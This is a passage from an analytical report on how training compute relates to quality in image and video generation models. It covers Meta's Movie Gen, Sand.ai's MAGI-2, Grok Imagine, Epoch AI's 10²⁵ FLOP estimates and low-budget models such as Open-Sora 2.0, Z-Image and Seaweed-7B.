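This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Meta's largest budget was less than twice its smallest. Over that range, the best size would rise by 30% if it grows as the square root of compute, or by 37% if it grows as compute to the power of 0.6. The four sizes tested, each nearly twice the last, are too far apart to distinguish between those rates. The test also covered only the image stage, with no video.

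The result also conflicts with the Abra study, which found a best ratio of 165 tokens per parameter at the same image resolution. At 10²² FLOP, the smallest model Meta tested, with 5 billion parameters, trains on about 67 tokens per parameter, and larger models train on fewer. If the best size was within Meta's range, the best ratio was therefore 67 or less. Meta used the same training settings for all four sizes, a practice that distorted the results of several earlier studies. The two teams also used different autoencoders, so their tokens are not equivalent.

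Movie Gen's image stage used about 17 tokens per parameter, but all three stages together used about 306. Llama 3.1 405B, the language model that Meta sized with its scaling law, used 39. Meta did not train a smaller or larger Movie Gen through all the stages, so nobody knows whether 30 billion parameters was the best choice.

### Does a lower loss mean better video?

Meta also checked whether people liked the model's videos more as its validation loss fell. During the high-resolution stage, raters compared videos from later and earlier versions of the model. The table gives the later version's net win rate, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The number of extra clips is calculated from the batch sizes in *Movie Gen*.

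| Training steps compared | Extra clips | Overall quality | Frame consistency | Natural motion | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,200 and 15,600 | 8.3 million | +16.0 | +9.0 | +7.7 | +5.7 |
| 15,600 and 19,200 | 5.5 million | +13.7 | −0.7 | +5.7 | +3.3 |
| 26,400 and 37,000 | 11.4 million | +0.4 | −4.3 | −2.0 | +3.1 |
| 54,000 and 59,000 | 2.6 million | +6.3 | −1.3 | +3.0 | +8.0 |

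The later version won on overall quality and on matching the prompt in all four comparisons, and the team concluded that validation loss can replace human ratings during development. The results suggest a weaker link between loss and ratings than that conclusion implies. When Meta compared Movie Gen with other products, the overall score had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the same variation applies here, only the first two gains in overall quality are clear. The third comparison involved the most extra training but showed almost no gain, and frames became slightly less consistent in three of the four comparisons.

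All four comparisons also follow a single model through its training, so loss could still misrank models of different sizes, as it did in the Rubik's Cube study. Even so, loss may be a better guide to video quality than FVD, which Meta's team found did not match human ratings.

Some changes that needed little or no extra compute helped at least as much as longer training. Fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked videos gave a net win rate of 34.7 points over the model before fine-tuning. In experiments with 5-billion-parameter models, *Movie Gen* reports gains of 18.6 points from using the Llama design instead of an ordinary diffusion transformer and 16.5 points from using flow matching instead of another form of diffusion training. These figures come from separate comparisons, so they cannot be added together.

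### What a large cluster delivers

Developers often announce how many chips they have, but not how much compute a particular model took. The two are related by

C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the run achieves, and t is the training time. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the calculation is as follows.

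1. At peak speed, the chips together perform 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
3. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds.
4. The total is therefore about 10²⁵ FLOP.

The H100's peak speed is almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, Meta's 6,144 chips could have done all of Movie Gen's main training in about 15 days, though the actual run used fewer chips in its early stages. Nvidia used the same maximum number of H100s for its language model Nemotron-4 340B, but *Compute-intensive models* puts that model's training compute at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 83 days at the utilisation Nvidia reported. Cluster size is therefore a poor guide to a model's training compute unless the length of the run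 is also known.

Longer runs have contributed almost as much as bigger clusters to the growth in AI training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in the largest runs has grown about 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold.

With ten times as many chips, a developer could finish the same run in about a tenth of the time, if the chips stayed equally busy. That would not make the model better, because the total compute would be the same, so any benefit would depend on how the developer used the time saved.

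One option is to train on longer clips. Doubling the length of a Movie Gen clip would raise its training compute about 3.2 times, because there would be twice as many tokens and each would need twice as much computation for attention. Memory also limits clip length. According to *Movie Gen*, a server with eight H100s could process 48 small images at once but only one or two high-resolution clips, so Meta had to split the work on each clip across several chips. Even so, it could not fit longer clips in memory when training its upscaling model, which worked on 14 frames at a time and needed a separate fix for visible jumps between segments.

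More chips can also process larger batches. When Meta doubled its cluster from 3,072 to 6,144 chips during the low-resolution video stage, the batch size doubled and the validation loss dropped significantly. But Yin and colleagues found that batches can become too large.

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments and other work besides final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 10% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese language-model developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, which makes the Hailuo video models. With a larger cluster, a company can run more experiments and may find better data, settings and designs. A company with ten times as many chips could therefore produce a much better model even if its final run were no larger than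 a competitor's.

### Grok Imagine in three months

xAI's Grok Imagine shows how quickly a company can build a video model if it already has a large cluster. Ethan He, who had led work on Nvidia's Cosmos video model, joined xAI in mid-2025. In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, a podcast interview, Ethan He said that xAI had no data, model or infrastructure for video at the time. A few engineers released Grok Imagine 0.9, which generates video and sound together, three months later. Cosmos had taken about a year.

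Ethan He credited the speed to a close-knit team with few meetings, experience from Cosmos, and xAI's existing systems for handling data and running models. The most important factor was how many times a day the team could change something, train a model and check whether it had improved. Many of the largest quality gains came from fixing small bugs in the data and the training code, not from new algorithms.

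By this account, compute improved Grok Imagine partly by helping the team find its mistakes sooner. Ethan He expects this to matter more as AI systems take over programming. A new training method used to take weeks to write, and the chips could sit idle while the team waited. Now an engineer can have one ready within hours, so the number of chips again limits how many ideas a team can test.

The interview also covers storage, which FLOP counts leave out. Ethan He would not discuss xAI's process but gave a general example. A billion videos of 5 megabytes each take up 5 petabytes, and the latents the encoder produces take up about as much again. With copies and other material, a developer may need tens of petabytes, and each training run may have to download all of it. Ethan He put the cost of storage and data transfer at a few million dollars a month.

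Prices that the hosts looked up during the interview make this plausible. Storing 5 petabytes on Amazon's cloud service costs about $100,000 a month, and downloading it once costs about $230,000. At those rates, a developer who stored 30 petabytes and downloaded everything once a month would pay about $2 million a month. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Over three months, storage and downloads could therefore add more than 40% to that cost. Companies with their own storage would pay less, but they would still have to supply data fast enough to keep their chips busy.

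*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that Grok Imagine 1.0 ranked first in the Artificial Analysis video arena at launch, for generating video both from text and from images. xAI disclosed nothing about how it built the model. The company trained its language model Grok-3 on 100,000 H100s, which can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, but nobody outside xAI knows how much of that capacity went to video. We therefore cannot use Grok Imagine's ranking to determine how quality depends on compute.

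### Which video models passed 10²⁵ FLOP?

Epoch AI tried to identify every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 it had found 33, mostly language models. Three were video generators: Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch labelled its compute estimates for all three speculative, since neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had published enough information to calculate the figures directly.

Epoch compared other video models with Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute it described as slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. It concluded that Sora and Veo 2 had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because it judged their video to be better, partly from user preferences and leaderboards, and because OpenAI and Google had more computing resources than Meta. It thought other leading video models probably had not, but it could not rule out Kling and Seedance, two highly rated Chinese models.

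Movie Gen is further from the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold than this reasoning assumes. Epoch's own database lists its training compute as 1.65 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. Including attention raises the estimate to only about a third. A model trained with twice as much compute as Movie Gen could therefore still be well below the threshold.

In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI released to the public. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch allowed a one-in-five chance that the true figure was outside the range. The 10²⁵ threshold is in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, so Sora Turbo is roughly as likely as not to have passed it.

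Epoch found no dedicated image or audio generator trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For images, it compared the leading models with Stable Diffusion 3, whose reported training compute was less than 10²³ FLOP. Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the leaderboards even though its developer probably could not afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch lists GPT-4o, which also generates images and sound, as a language model, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

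### Why quality is a poor guide to compute

Epoch's estimates can help readers guess which models might be above a compute threshold, but they cannot show that more compute leads to better video. Epoch inferred that Sora and Veo used more compute than Movie Gen partly because their output looked better, so the estimates would rise with quality because of Epoch's own assumption. The developers' resources are separate evidence, but they only show how much compute a company could have used.

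The rankings behind the inference are also uncertain. In Meta's own test, raters preferred Movie Gen to Sora by a net 8 points on overall quality, a moderate lead given the margin of error. By Epoch AI's reasoning, that result would suggest that Sora used less compute than Movie Gen. Meta compared Movie Gen with the examples OpenAI had published, which were probably among Sora's best, and chose one of five Movie Gen videos for each prompt to make the test fairer. Epoch did not say which preference tests it relied on and may have had a later version of Sora in mind.

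Hailuo 02 is another difficult case because MiniMax changed the model's design and scale together, so its success does not show how much either contributed. The Decoder's *MiniMax's Hailuo 02 tops Google Veo 3 in user benchmarks* reports that it ranked above Veo 3 at a much lower price per video. MiniMax's total budget for research and development compute was only about $141 million in the year that Denain and Wu examined. The company said a new design made training and generation 2.5 times more efficient by compressing videos heavily when they are noisy and processing them in full only when they are clearer. According to KrASIA's *MiniMax finds its “aha moment”*, Hailuo 02 also had three times as many parameters as its predecessor and four times as much training data. That implies about 12 times as much compute before any efficiency gain, if the compute per parameter for each example stayed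 the same.

Epoch tested how well benchmark scores predict training compute for language models, and its estimates differed from the known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not run the same test for video models, because developers rarely publish either comparable scores or compute figures. The error is probably larger for video, since a better design and better settings alone gave Chimera the equivalent of nearly seven times more compute.

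### Video compared with language models

In 2026, Denain and Wu estimated that the final training run of Hailuo 02 cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. With chip prices and utilisation at the middle of their assumed ranges, $18 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain and Wu did not know the model's actual compute, but they considered the cost estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

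The table compares these figures with estimates for large language models. The figures come from *Compute-intensive models*, except those for Hailuo 02 and Sora Turbo.

| Model | Type | Training compute in FLOP | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Gen | Video | 1.65 × 10²⁴ (3.2 × 10²⁴ with attention) | Size and tokens |
| Hailuo 02 | Video | About 7 × 10²⁴ | Estimated cost |
| Sora Turbo | Video | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Epoch's judgment |
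| Nemotron-4 340B | Language | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Size and tokens |
| GPT-4 | Language | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published by Meta |
| Grok-3 | Language | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Cluster and company statements |

Meta used more than ten times as much compute to train its largest Llama model as it used for Movie Gen, which came out less than three months later. Grok-3, from early 2025, took well over a hundred times as much as Movie Gen. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models were trained with similar amounts of compute until 2020, when the amount used for language models began to grow much faster. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

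In the Latent Space interview, Ethan He compared the cost of training current video models to that of a medium-sized language model, with perhaps 20 billion active parameters and tens of trillions of visual tokens. For 20 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Movie Gen's figure. Attention over long clips could easily double that, and he added that the systems for training video models may be less efficient than those for text.

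## MAGI-2: one video model line scaled up within months

Unlike most developers of commercial video models, Sand.ai has published enough information to estimate the training compute of two sizes of the same model. The Beijing company, founded in 2024, released MAGI-2 Preview in August 2026 and MAGI-2, a much larger model of the same design, in November. Both are mixture-of-experts diffusion transformers that put text, video and sound into a single sequence of tokens, so they generate a clip and its soundtrack together.

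Sand.ai's *MAGI-2* (2026), the announcement of the larger model, reports the parameter counts, the Elo ratings and the 4 trillion training tokens, roughly three times as many as Preview had. The other token and compute figures in the table are derived from these.

| | MAGI-2 Preview | MAGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 114 billion | 480 billion |
| Active parameters | 6 billion | 28 billion |
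| Training tokens | about 1.3 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | about 220 | about 140 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Longest clip | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Average arena Elo | 998.5 | 1150.3 |

### Fourteen times the compute

The 6ND estimate counts only the active parameters.

1. For MAGI-2, 6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) gives 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP.
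2. For Preview, 6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (1.33 × 10¹²) gives 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.
3. The ratio is 14, from 4.7 times as many active parameters and three times as much data.

If "roughly three times" means between 2.5 and 3.5 times, compute grew 12 to 16 times. The same formula puts Movie Gen's compute at about 2.5 times MAGI-2's, and some undisclosed commercial runs probably used more, so MAGI-2 was not an especially large run for a video model.

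As with Movie Gen, the formula leaves out attention. ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026), a summary of the smaller model's technical report, lists 40 layers and a width of 3,072 for that model. With those dimensions, attention takes as much compute as the active parameters once a sequence reaches about 24,000 tokens, if every token attends to every other. MAGI-2 generates clips three times as long as Preview's. If it also trained on longer clips, attention added proportionally more to its compute than to Preview's, and the true increase in compute was more than fourteenfold.

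Sand.ai also built on networks that others had trained. According to the *MAGI-2 Preview* model card, Preview processes prompts with Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with more than four times as many parameters as Preview uses for each token, and its video and sound autoencoders come from other projects. The estimate excludes the compute used to train these networks, as well as fine-tuning and the separate network that enlarges the finished video.

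The figure of 4 trillion tokens seems to be the size of Sand.ai's collection, and MAGI-2 may have processed a different number. *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (Zhidongxi 智东西, 2026) reports that Sand.ai labelled about a billion samples averaging some 4,000 tokens each, which gives the same total. If the model trained on everything twice, its compute would be double the estimate. The average is also low for video, since one of Movie Gen's high-resolution clips had 73,728 tokens. Unless Sand.ai compresses video much more heavily, many of the samples must have been still images or short, low-resolution clips.

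Sand.ai put more of the extra compute into model size than into data. Active parameters grew as about C^0.58, slightly faster than the C^0.53 to C^0.56 that Ge and colleagues found for video. Their law would give about 12 billion active parameters at Preview's compute budget and 51 billion at MAGI-2's. The law of Yin and colleagues would give about 5 billion and 15 billion. Both models are between these sizes, so neither is clearly the wrong size for its budget.

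### Why experts are hard to train across many chips

A mixture of experts reduces the FLOP a large model needs, but makes the model awkward to run because the experts do not fit on one chip. The usual solution is to spread the experts across chips, which is called expert parallelism. A small network called a router picks k experts for each token, then the system sends k copies of the token to the chips that hold those experts and collects the results.

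*Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (Cui, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with this arrangement. Traffic between chips grows in proportion to k. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so the chips that hold them take longer and the rest have to wait. The chips also have to exchange counts of how many tokens each will receive before they can exchange the tokens, because those counts aren't known in advance. Long sequences increase the amount of data to move, and Sand.ai adds that mixing video, sound and reference material in one sequence often makes the imbalance worse.

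The solution that Cui and colleagues proposed, and that Sand.ai adopted, is to send the data before choosing the experts. In Preview, it works like this:

1. The network splits each token's 3,072 numbers into 12 slices, or heads, of 256 numbers.
2. Each head belongs to a particular chip, and the system sends every slice to its chip. The size of this transfer is always the same.
3. On that chip, the head's own router picks 6 of the head's 256 experts, which are all stored locally.
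4. The chips send the processed slices back, and the network joins them into one token again.

Each token's 3,072 numbers are therefore sent out only once, however many experts process them. Conventional routing to six experts on other chips would require sending up to 18,432 numbers. Preview has 3,072 tiny experts in each of 36 layers. Their dimensions imply that they hold about 109 billion of the model's 114 billion parameters, and each token uses only 2.3% of them.

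Cui and colleagues tested the method on small language models trained on 10 billion tokens of text. With k = 4, it cut traffic to a quarter. A model with 4 billion parameters in total finished training in 34 hours instead of 55 and performed about as well as the conventional version. A model with 2 billion finished only 11% faster. The basic method can use no more chips than there are heads, so larger clusters must combine it with other ways of dividing the work. Sand.ai did this with its own software, which spreads each expert's parameters over several chips.

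The gain at full scale was smaller. QbitAI (量子位), in *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), reports that the multi-head design trained about 22% faster than LatentMoE at 480 billion parameters and equal FLOP. LatentMoE is a stronger baseline than the one Cui and colleagues beat by the widest margin, because it already compresses tokens before sending them, though it still chooses the experts first. The speed-up lets the same chips deliver about 22% more FLOP in the same time, but it does not make each FLOP more effective. Sand.ai says it chose the design mainly for this speed-up and less for any improvement in the model itself.

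### A gain of 152 Elo points

Sand.ai measured the improvement in the video arena run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The ratings cover four tasks: generating video from text or from an image, each with and without sound. MAGI-2's average rating was 151.8 points higher than Preview's, so people should prefer its clips about 71% of the time. That percentage is approximate because the gap may differ between tasks, in which case the average gap does not convert exactly into an average win rate.

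If pre-training compute caused the whole gain, each doubling of compute added about 40 points, equivalent to a 56% win rate over a model trained with half as much. At that rate, the 22% faster training would add about 11 points if Sand.ai used the saved time to train more. But two models are too few to tell whether every doubling adds the same amount, so neither number is a basis for forecasting the next model.

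MAGI-2 also moved up the rankings. Zhidongxi's earlier article *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026) reported that Preview had entered the image-to-video list in sixth place. Accounts of MAGI-2's position differ. On launch day in China, Yang (杨, 2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, put it second in the world, while Zhidongxi put it first for image-to-video, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Faisal (2026), in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, describes a tie for first at 1163 points. A lead of a few points that changed as votes came in would explain all three accounts. On 1 December, Leiphone's (雷峰网) *热到融化的城市、十年后的自己、一条街的一千年* still listed it first for image-to-video. A day later, The Korea Times' *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* (2026) reported that Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and MiniMax's H3 were also in the top ten.

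Individual reviewers were a little less impressed than the voters. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *AI视频模型也终于迎来了斩杀线，它的名字，叫MAGI-2。*, had expected little and was surprised, but rated the quality at about "Seedance 2.3", slightly below Seedance 2.5. Faisal mentions another review that found MAGI-2 less reliable than its rivals on precise camera moves and sound.

### Sudoku and unscripted camera work

Sand.ai reports that the larger model could do things nobody had explicitly trained it to do, such as solving a 9×9 Sudoku. The company gave MAGI-2 a picture of a puzzle and an instruction to make a video of the solution, without the answer or any of the steps. It also switched off prompt enhancement, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before generation. In the resulting video, the digits appeared one after another, and the finished grid obeyed the rules.

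A random filling of 50 empty cells would almost never be valid, so a correct grid is not a lucky guess. But this was one demonstration, and the published accounts don't say how many puzzles Sand.ai tried, how hard they were, how many attempts it made, or whether Preview failed the same puzzles. Preview's results matter most, because the company attributes the ability to the model's scale. If MAGI-2 encodes prompts as Preview does, a language model with 27 billion parameters still processes the instruction, though not necessarily the puzzle, even with prompt enhancement switched off. Sudoku answers are easy to check automatically, so testing both models on a few hundred new puzzles would settle much of this.

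The other examples involve planning a scene. In one, Lu Su and Zhuge Liang, two figures from Chinese history, talk in a boat. The prompt included reference pictures and three moments in the plot, but no camera angles or cuts: Lu Su sits down, the two talk, and Lu Su's expression changes when Zhuge Liang guesses why he has come. QbitAI reports that MAGI-2 chose sensible angles and added close-ups and changes of expression that were not in the script. In Zhidongxi's own test, a short prompt for a science-fiction trailer produced a wide shot of a city, a medium shot following the main character, an explosion that was not in the prompt, and a final shot of her running away.

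These are weaker evidence than the Sudoku. Every generator has to fill in what a prompt leaves out, and Sand.ai deliberately trained on footage with frequent cuts, so MAGI-2 may have learned common editing patterns without planning a story. There is also no correct answer to check. The explosion counted as a plot twist in one test, while the review that Faisal cites complained about an unrequested character.

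Sand.ai published exact numbers for one test of control. In 12 attempts to place a cut at a specified time, MAGI-2 made every cut, with an average error of 0.028 seconds and a maximum of 0.08, or two frames. The company compared MAGI-2 only with other developers' models, which it said were typically off by nearly a second, so the test doesn't show how much this skill improved from Preview.

### What else changed

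Sand.ai changed its data, its fine-tuning and its upscaling along with the size of the training run, and all of these affect what arena voters see.

The data grew more varied as well as larger. Developers often discard untidy footage to make their models' videos look better, which Sand.ai calls the "data filtering trap". Sand.ai kept scenes with several people interacting, rapid cuts, writing on screen and complicated sound. This mostly continued the approach taken with Preview, whose developers had already shifted their effort from removing footage to describing it accurately. Nobody outside the company knows how far the two models' training data differ.

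After pre-training, Sand.ai used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to improve lighting, texture, hair, materials and sound. Fine-tuning after pre-training can matter as much as a large increase in compute. When Meta fine-tuned Movie Gen on hand-picked videos, the new version had a net win rate of 34.7 points over the earlier one, equivalent to about 126 Elo points if ties count as half a win. Fine-tuning may have given MAGI-2 a much smaller gain over Preview, especially if Preview had some fine-tuning too.

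Preview already generated video at 512×896 pixels and used a second network to upscale it to 1080p. MAGI-2's upscaler also receives the user's original reference pictures, so it can copy details of a face or a sign from them instead of inventing them. Sand.ai says this noticeably improved small faces and text in long clips. Voters can easily notice such improvements, which did not come from the fourteenfold increase.

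These changes probably helped on balance, since Sand.ai made them to improve the videos. If so, 151.8 points is an upper limit on the contribution of pre-training compute. Sand.ai found that fine-tuning for attractive pictures made the clips more cinematic but made the model's reasoning and generalisation harder to trigger. Such fine-tuning could raise an arena rating while reducing the Sudoku ability, so the two don't measure the same improvement.

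Observations of the model before fine-tuning avoid part of this problem. Sand.ai says that validation loss fell steadily as it scaled up, and that by the end of pre-training the model produced far fewer extra fingers and collapsing movements, which developers used to fix afterwards. It attributes this to the larger model and data set together. It gives no loss values or error counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

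A cleaner test would compare the two designs before any fine-tuning, with the same data mixture, captions, autoencoders, upscaler, prompts and clip length. Training each size on both 1.3 trillion and 4 trillion tokens would also separate the effect of parameters from that of data. This would require two more models. Sand.ai could get MAGI-2's design trained on 1.3 trillion tokens with almost no extra compute by saving a copy of MAGI-2 a third of the way through training, provided the learning rate at that point suited a run of that length. Training Preview's design on 4 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of what MAGI-2 took.

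Outsiders can already download Preview. Sand.ai has promised to release MAGI-2's weights and a detailed technical report, but by 29 November it had set no date for either, according to Faisal. If the release includes the model from before fine-tuning, anyone with enough chips could run both models' clips through the same upscaler and ask people which they prefer. That would remove two of the three other causes and leave only the difference in data.

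## Strong image and video models trained on small budgets

Few developers can afford a run as large as Movie Gen's, but some have built competitive models for much less. *Open-Sora 2.0* (HPC-AI Tech, 2025), *Z-Image* (Alibaba, 2025) and *Seaweed-7B* (ByteDance, 2025) describe three of them in detail. HPC-AI Tech and Alibaba calculated their costs at $2 per chip-hour, and the table applies the same price to Seaweed-7B. The compute estimates are based on chip-hours and utilisation. The developers of the two video models reported utilisation of 36% to 38%, and the estimate for Z-Image assumes 40%.

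| | Open-Sora 2.0 | Z-Image | Seaweed-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Video | Images | Video |
| Parameters | 11 billion | 6 billion | 7 billion |
| Training data | 70 million clips | Large internal image collections | About 100 million clips |
| Chip-hours | 100,000 (H200) | 314,000 (H800) | 665,000 (H100) |
| Cost | $200,000 | $628,000 | $1.3 million |
| Estimated compute | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 × 10²³ FLOP |

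Some of these budgets are not small. Movie Gen used about 25 times as much compute as Open-Sora 2.0, but only three to four times as much as Seaweed-7B. Z-Image used about as much compute as the largest Parti model and over four times as much as Stable Diffusion 3.

### Results against larger models

ByteDance tested Seaweed-7B in MagicArena, where more than 500 people compared videos and each model took part in at least 7,000 comparisons. For generating video from an image, Seaweed-7B came second with a rating of 1,047, behind Kling 1.6 at 1,065. Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters) had 1,015 and HunyuanVideo (13 billion) had 944, so people should prefer Seaweed-7B to Wan 2.1 about 55% of the time and to HunyuanVideo about 64% of the time. Seaweed-7B also beat Sora and Veo 2 at generating video from an image, and came second to Veo 2 at generating video from text.

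In HPC-AI Tech's own test of Open-Sora 2.0, ten professional evaluators compared it with other models on 100 prompts, without knowing which model had made each video. Open-Sora 2.0 beat HunyuanVideo, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and the other models on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, match to the prompt and motion. With only 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a narrow win could be due to chance.

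Alibaba entered Z-Image-Turbo, a fast version of its Z-Image model, in two arenas. It ranked eighth in the Artificial Analysis image arena, the highest of any model with public weights, and fourth in an arena on Alibaba's own website. In Alibaba's arena, it scored 1,025 points and the company's 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image scored 1,008, a difference within the margin of error. Z-Image had a clearer lead in a direct comparison with FLUX.2 dev, a 32-billion-parameter model. Three annotators judged each of 222 samples, and Z-Image won 46.4% of the comparisons, tied 41.0% and lost 12.6%.

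A model can therefore be as popular as one with two to five times as many parameters. The evidence about training compute is weaker, because ByteDance and Alibaba say that leading rivals used far more compute but give no figures for the models that their own models beat.

A small model can also have a large training budget. By the 6ND formula, Z-Image's estimated compute corresponds to about 12 trillion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, which is ten times the best ratio in the Abra study. At Abra's ratio, the same compute would train a model with about 19 billion parameters, close to the size of Qwen-Image. The estimate is rough because the chip-hours also cover attention and fine-tuning. But it suggests that Alibaba, like Meta with LLaMA-3 8B, trained the model well past the compute-optimal point so that it would cost less to run.

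### How the developers saved compute

Training at low resolution first gives the largest saving per clip. On eight chips, Open-Sora 2.0 could train on 3.2 long clips per second at 256 pixels but only 0.08 at 768 pixels, which is 40 times slower. HPC-AI Tech therefore did most of its training at 256 pixels. The main stage cost $107,500 and would have cost about $4.3 million at 768 pixels. The team then trained on 5 million clips at 768 pixels for $73,700. This last step worked better when the model received the first frame as an image, probably because it then mainly had to generate motion, which it had already learned at low resolution. The team did not train a second model at high resolution throughout, so the compute saved at equal quality is unknown.

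Stronger compression reduces the compute needed for each clip, but it can hurt quality. HPC-AI Tech built an autoencoder that shrinks frames 32-fold in height and width instead of 8-fold. This cut a five-second clip from 76,000 tokens to 19,000 and made training 5.2 times faster and generation more than 10 times faster, but the videos were blurrier. The new autoencoder rebuilt real videos about as well as HunyuanVideo's, but the generator learned more slowly from the new latents, which hold 128 numbers per cell instead of 16, and the team ran out of compute before training had converged. The main Open-Sora 2.0 model still uses HunyuanVideo's autoencoder, so the $200,000 figure does not reflect this saving.

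ByteDance had more success with a smaller change, which was to have the autoencoder do all the compression. It compared this with a system in which the autoencoder compressed less and the transformer grouped neighbouring latents into patches, keeping the transformer's sequences the same length in both. The first system learned much faster and ended with better results, though ByteDance did not report how much compute this saved.

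Better data should also save compute, but the developers measured improvements in the data more carefully than the compute saved. ByteDance's filters cut the share of unusable clips from 42% to 2.9%. If a model learns nothing from unusable clips, filtering would let it learn as much with about 40% less training. The accuracy of ByteDance's short captions also rose from 84.8% to 90.8% when its captioning model wrote a detailed caption first. Neither figure comes from training a generator with and without the improvement. The best evidence on captions is still the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which more informative captions lowered the loss with no extra training.

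Alibaba used Z-Image's failures to find gaps in its training data. Squirrel fish, for example, is a Chinese dish, but a model trained without pictures of it may draw a squirrel combined with a fish. The company's system searches for more pictures of such subjects and adds them to the training set.

All the work after Z-Image's pre-training, including fine-tuning on chosen pictures, took 24,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the total. ByteDance fine-tuned Seaweed-7B on 700,000 videos that people had selected for how they looked. This improved colour and style but often made motion worse, and fine-tuning for too long made the model follow prompts less closely. ByteDance then asked annotators to pick the best and worst of four generated videos and trained the model on those choices, which reversed much of the decline in motion quality.

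Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, mainly saved compute during generation. The ordinary version of Z-Image runs its network about 100 times per picture, and the Turbo version runs it 8 times. ByteDance made a similar 8-pass version of Seaweed-7B, which had a win rate of 56% in one test, compared with 58% for the original. Distillation also reduced the compute needed to prepare training data. ByteDance trained a captioning model with 7 billion parameters to imitate one with 72 billion, then used the smaller model to caption millions of videos.

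### When a smaller model makes better pictures

The compute needed to generate a picture is the compute per denoising step multiplied by the number of steps, so a small model can take more steps than a large one with the same compute. In *Bigger is not Always Better*, Mei, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested whether small models taking more steps produce better pictures than large models taking fewer. They trained 12 image models with 39 million to 5 billion parameters on about 600 million captioned images, for 500,000 training steps each. They then generated pictures with different numbers of denoising steps, using the best guidance strength in each case, and compared the FID scores.

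One unit of compute here is one generation step of a model with 866 million parameters. With a budget of 3 units, that model can take three steps, and a model with 83 million parameters can take about 23. The 83-million-parameter model had the best FID at this budget. The largest model could not generate anything because a single step takes 5.17 units.

The larger models were better when all of them took 50 steps. The 5-billion-parameter model had an FID of 20.1, compared with 23.8 for a 223-million-parameter model, and larger models also produced finer detail. But the 5-billion-parameter model used about 17 times as much compute per picture as the smaller one. When Mei and colleagues fine-tuned the models to sharpen low-resolution photographs, the small models' advantage disappeared beyond about 20 steps.

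These results concern the compute used for generation and do not show that a smaller training budget gives a better model. They come from convolutional networks that were scored automatically, without human ratings. Distillation makes large models more practical by reducing the number of generation steps, but it did not remove the advantage of small ones. With about 8 units of generation compute, the 83-million-parameter model still matched a distilled model ten times its size.

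### Spending more compute on each picture

A small model can also generate several candidates and keep the best. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) compares PixArt-Σ, a small image model, with the larger FLUX.1-dev. With this kind of search, PixArt-Σ scored higher than FLUX.1-dev without search while using a tenth of the compute. With about twice FLUX.1-dev's compute, it scored much higher. Search did not make up for a large initial gap in quality. In tests on ImageNet, the medium-sized SiT-L could beat the larger SiT-XL on a small compute budget, but the much weaker SiT-B gained little.

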